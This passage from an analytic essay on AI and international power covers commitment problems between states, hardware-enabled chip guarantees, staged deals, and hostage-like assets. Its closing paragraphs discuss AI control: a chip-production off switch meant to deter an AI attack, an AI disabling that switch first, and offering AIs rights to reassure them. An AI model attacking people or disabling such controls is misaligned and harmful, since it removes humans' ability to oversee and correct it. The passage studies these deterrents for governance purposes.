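With the same numbers, this deal has to come early. A state would accept it only if it thought its chance of winning was no more than about 81 percent. After the race, the winner could raise its payoff from about 8.9 to 10 by keeping everything, and the same shift in power that made the promise valuable might leave the loser with no way to enforce it.

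Patell and Guest distinguish two reasons for doubting the leader's promise. The power shift problem is that a penalty that looks large today may be small compared with the gains from dominance. The type shift problem is that the government's intentions may change. If each new administration had a 90 percent chance of respecting the promise, the chance of five in a row doing so would be only 59 percent. Dominance itself could also make leaders more aggressive.

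Public promises are therefore weak protection on their own. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the United States gains from it. Other countries usually treat a state differently after it breaks a promise, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation.

A promise can prevent war without being completely convincing. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then destroy the rival's independence. The total risk is 10 percent. If the rival would go to war only over a risk above 8 percent, the United States can prevent war by persuading it that the chance of the United States using the advantage this way is 32 percent instead of 40. If the rival expects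 to catch up, the reassurance needs to last only until it does.

### Shared control, staged deals and hostages

Rivals could be more confident that the leader would show restraint if it needed their permission to become dominant. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices for AI chips that could require several states to approve large new training runs. In the oilfield example, the declining state would accept peace if the shift in power was small enough, and joint approval could help keep the shift that small.

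The devices might also help a state prove that its AI does not threaten others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes a guarantee that AI will not greatly change the balance of power from a narrower one that it will not threaten other states' sovereignty, particularly by making their nuclear deterrents useless. The narrower guarantee may be easier to accept because it would allow the leader to become much richer. But nobody yet has reliable tests for such claims, and listing every dangerous capability in advance would be hard. A state might also evade joint approval by secretly making chips without the devices.

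The parties could carry out a deal in stages, with other countries supplying chips and machines while the leader shares AI services and lets inspectors in. As with the oil instalments, the leader would have little left to lose near the end and might no longer need the others. The other countries therefore need some lasting control before the leader becomes independent, since promises of further payments would not be enough.

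Small concessions can make other states less safe. In one scenario in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, rivals discover a state's secret AI project, and the state offers them token concessions, then uses the months it has gained to become dominant. In another scenario, the rivals threaten the state until it joins an international project. That agreement is much safer for them because it leaves them with some control over the AI.

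The leader could also put up assets that it would lose if it broke its promise. A fixed sum of money would not work for long. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of the yearly output of a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3 percent after that economy has grown tenfold. Factories abroad might work better because their value would grow with the leader's wealth. If American companies built their robots in Germany, the German government could tax or seize the factories. But this would restrain the United States only if it couldn't take them back by force.

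Salib and Goldstein suggest a similar hostage for dealing with AIs: a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This would hurt the AIs more than people, because people do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware. Even an unreliable off switch could deter an attack. If trade is worth 4,500 points to an AI and a successful attack 5,000, a switch that reduces the attack's value to zero only has to work 10 percent of the time. The switch would not deter an AI that could disable it first, and a false alarm could needlessly destroy valuable chip factories.

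With an AI system, people are the stronger side for now and have to reassure a partner that may later be stronger. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to give AIs rights before the systems become dangerous. Paying an AI that people could still exploit for free would be a costly signal that they intend to cooperate. This may reassure the AI, but it gives people little evidence of what the AI will do once it is stronger. Even a sincere promise from today's model might not bind its successors, because further training can change an AI's goals.
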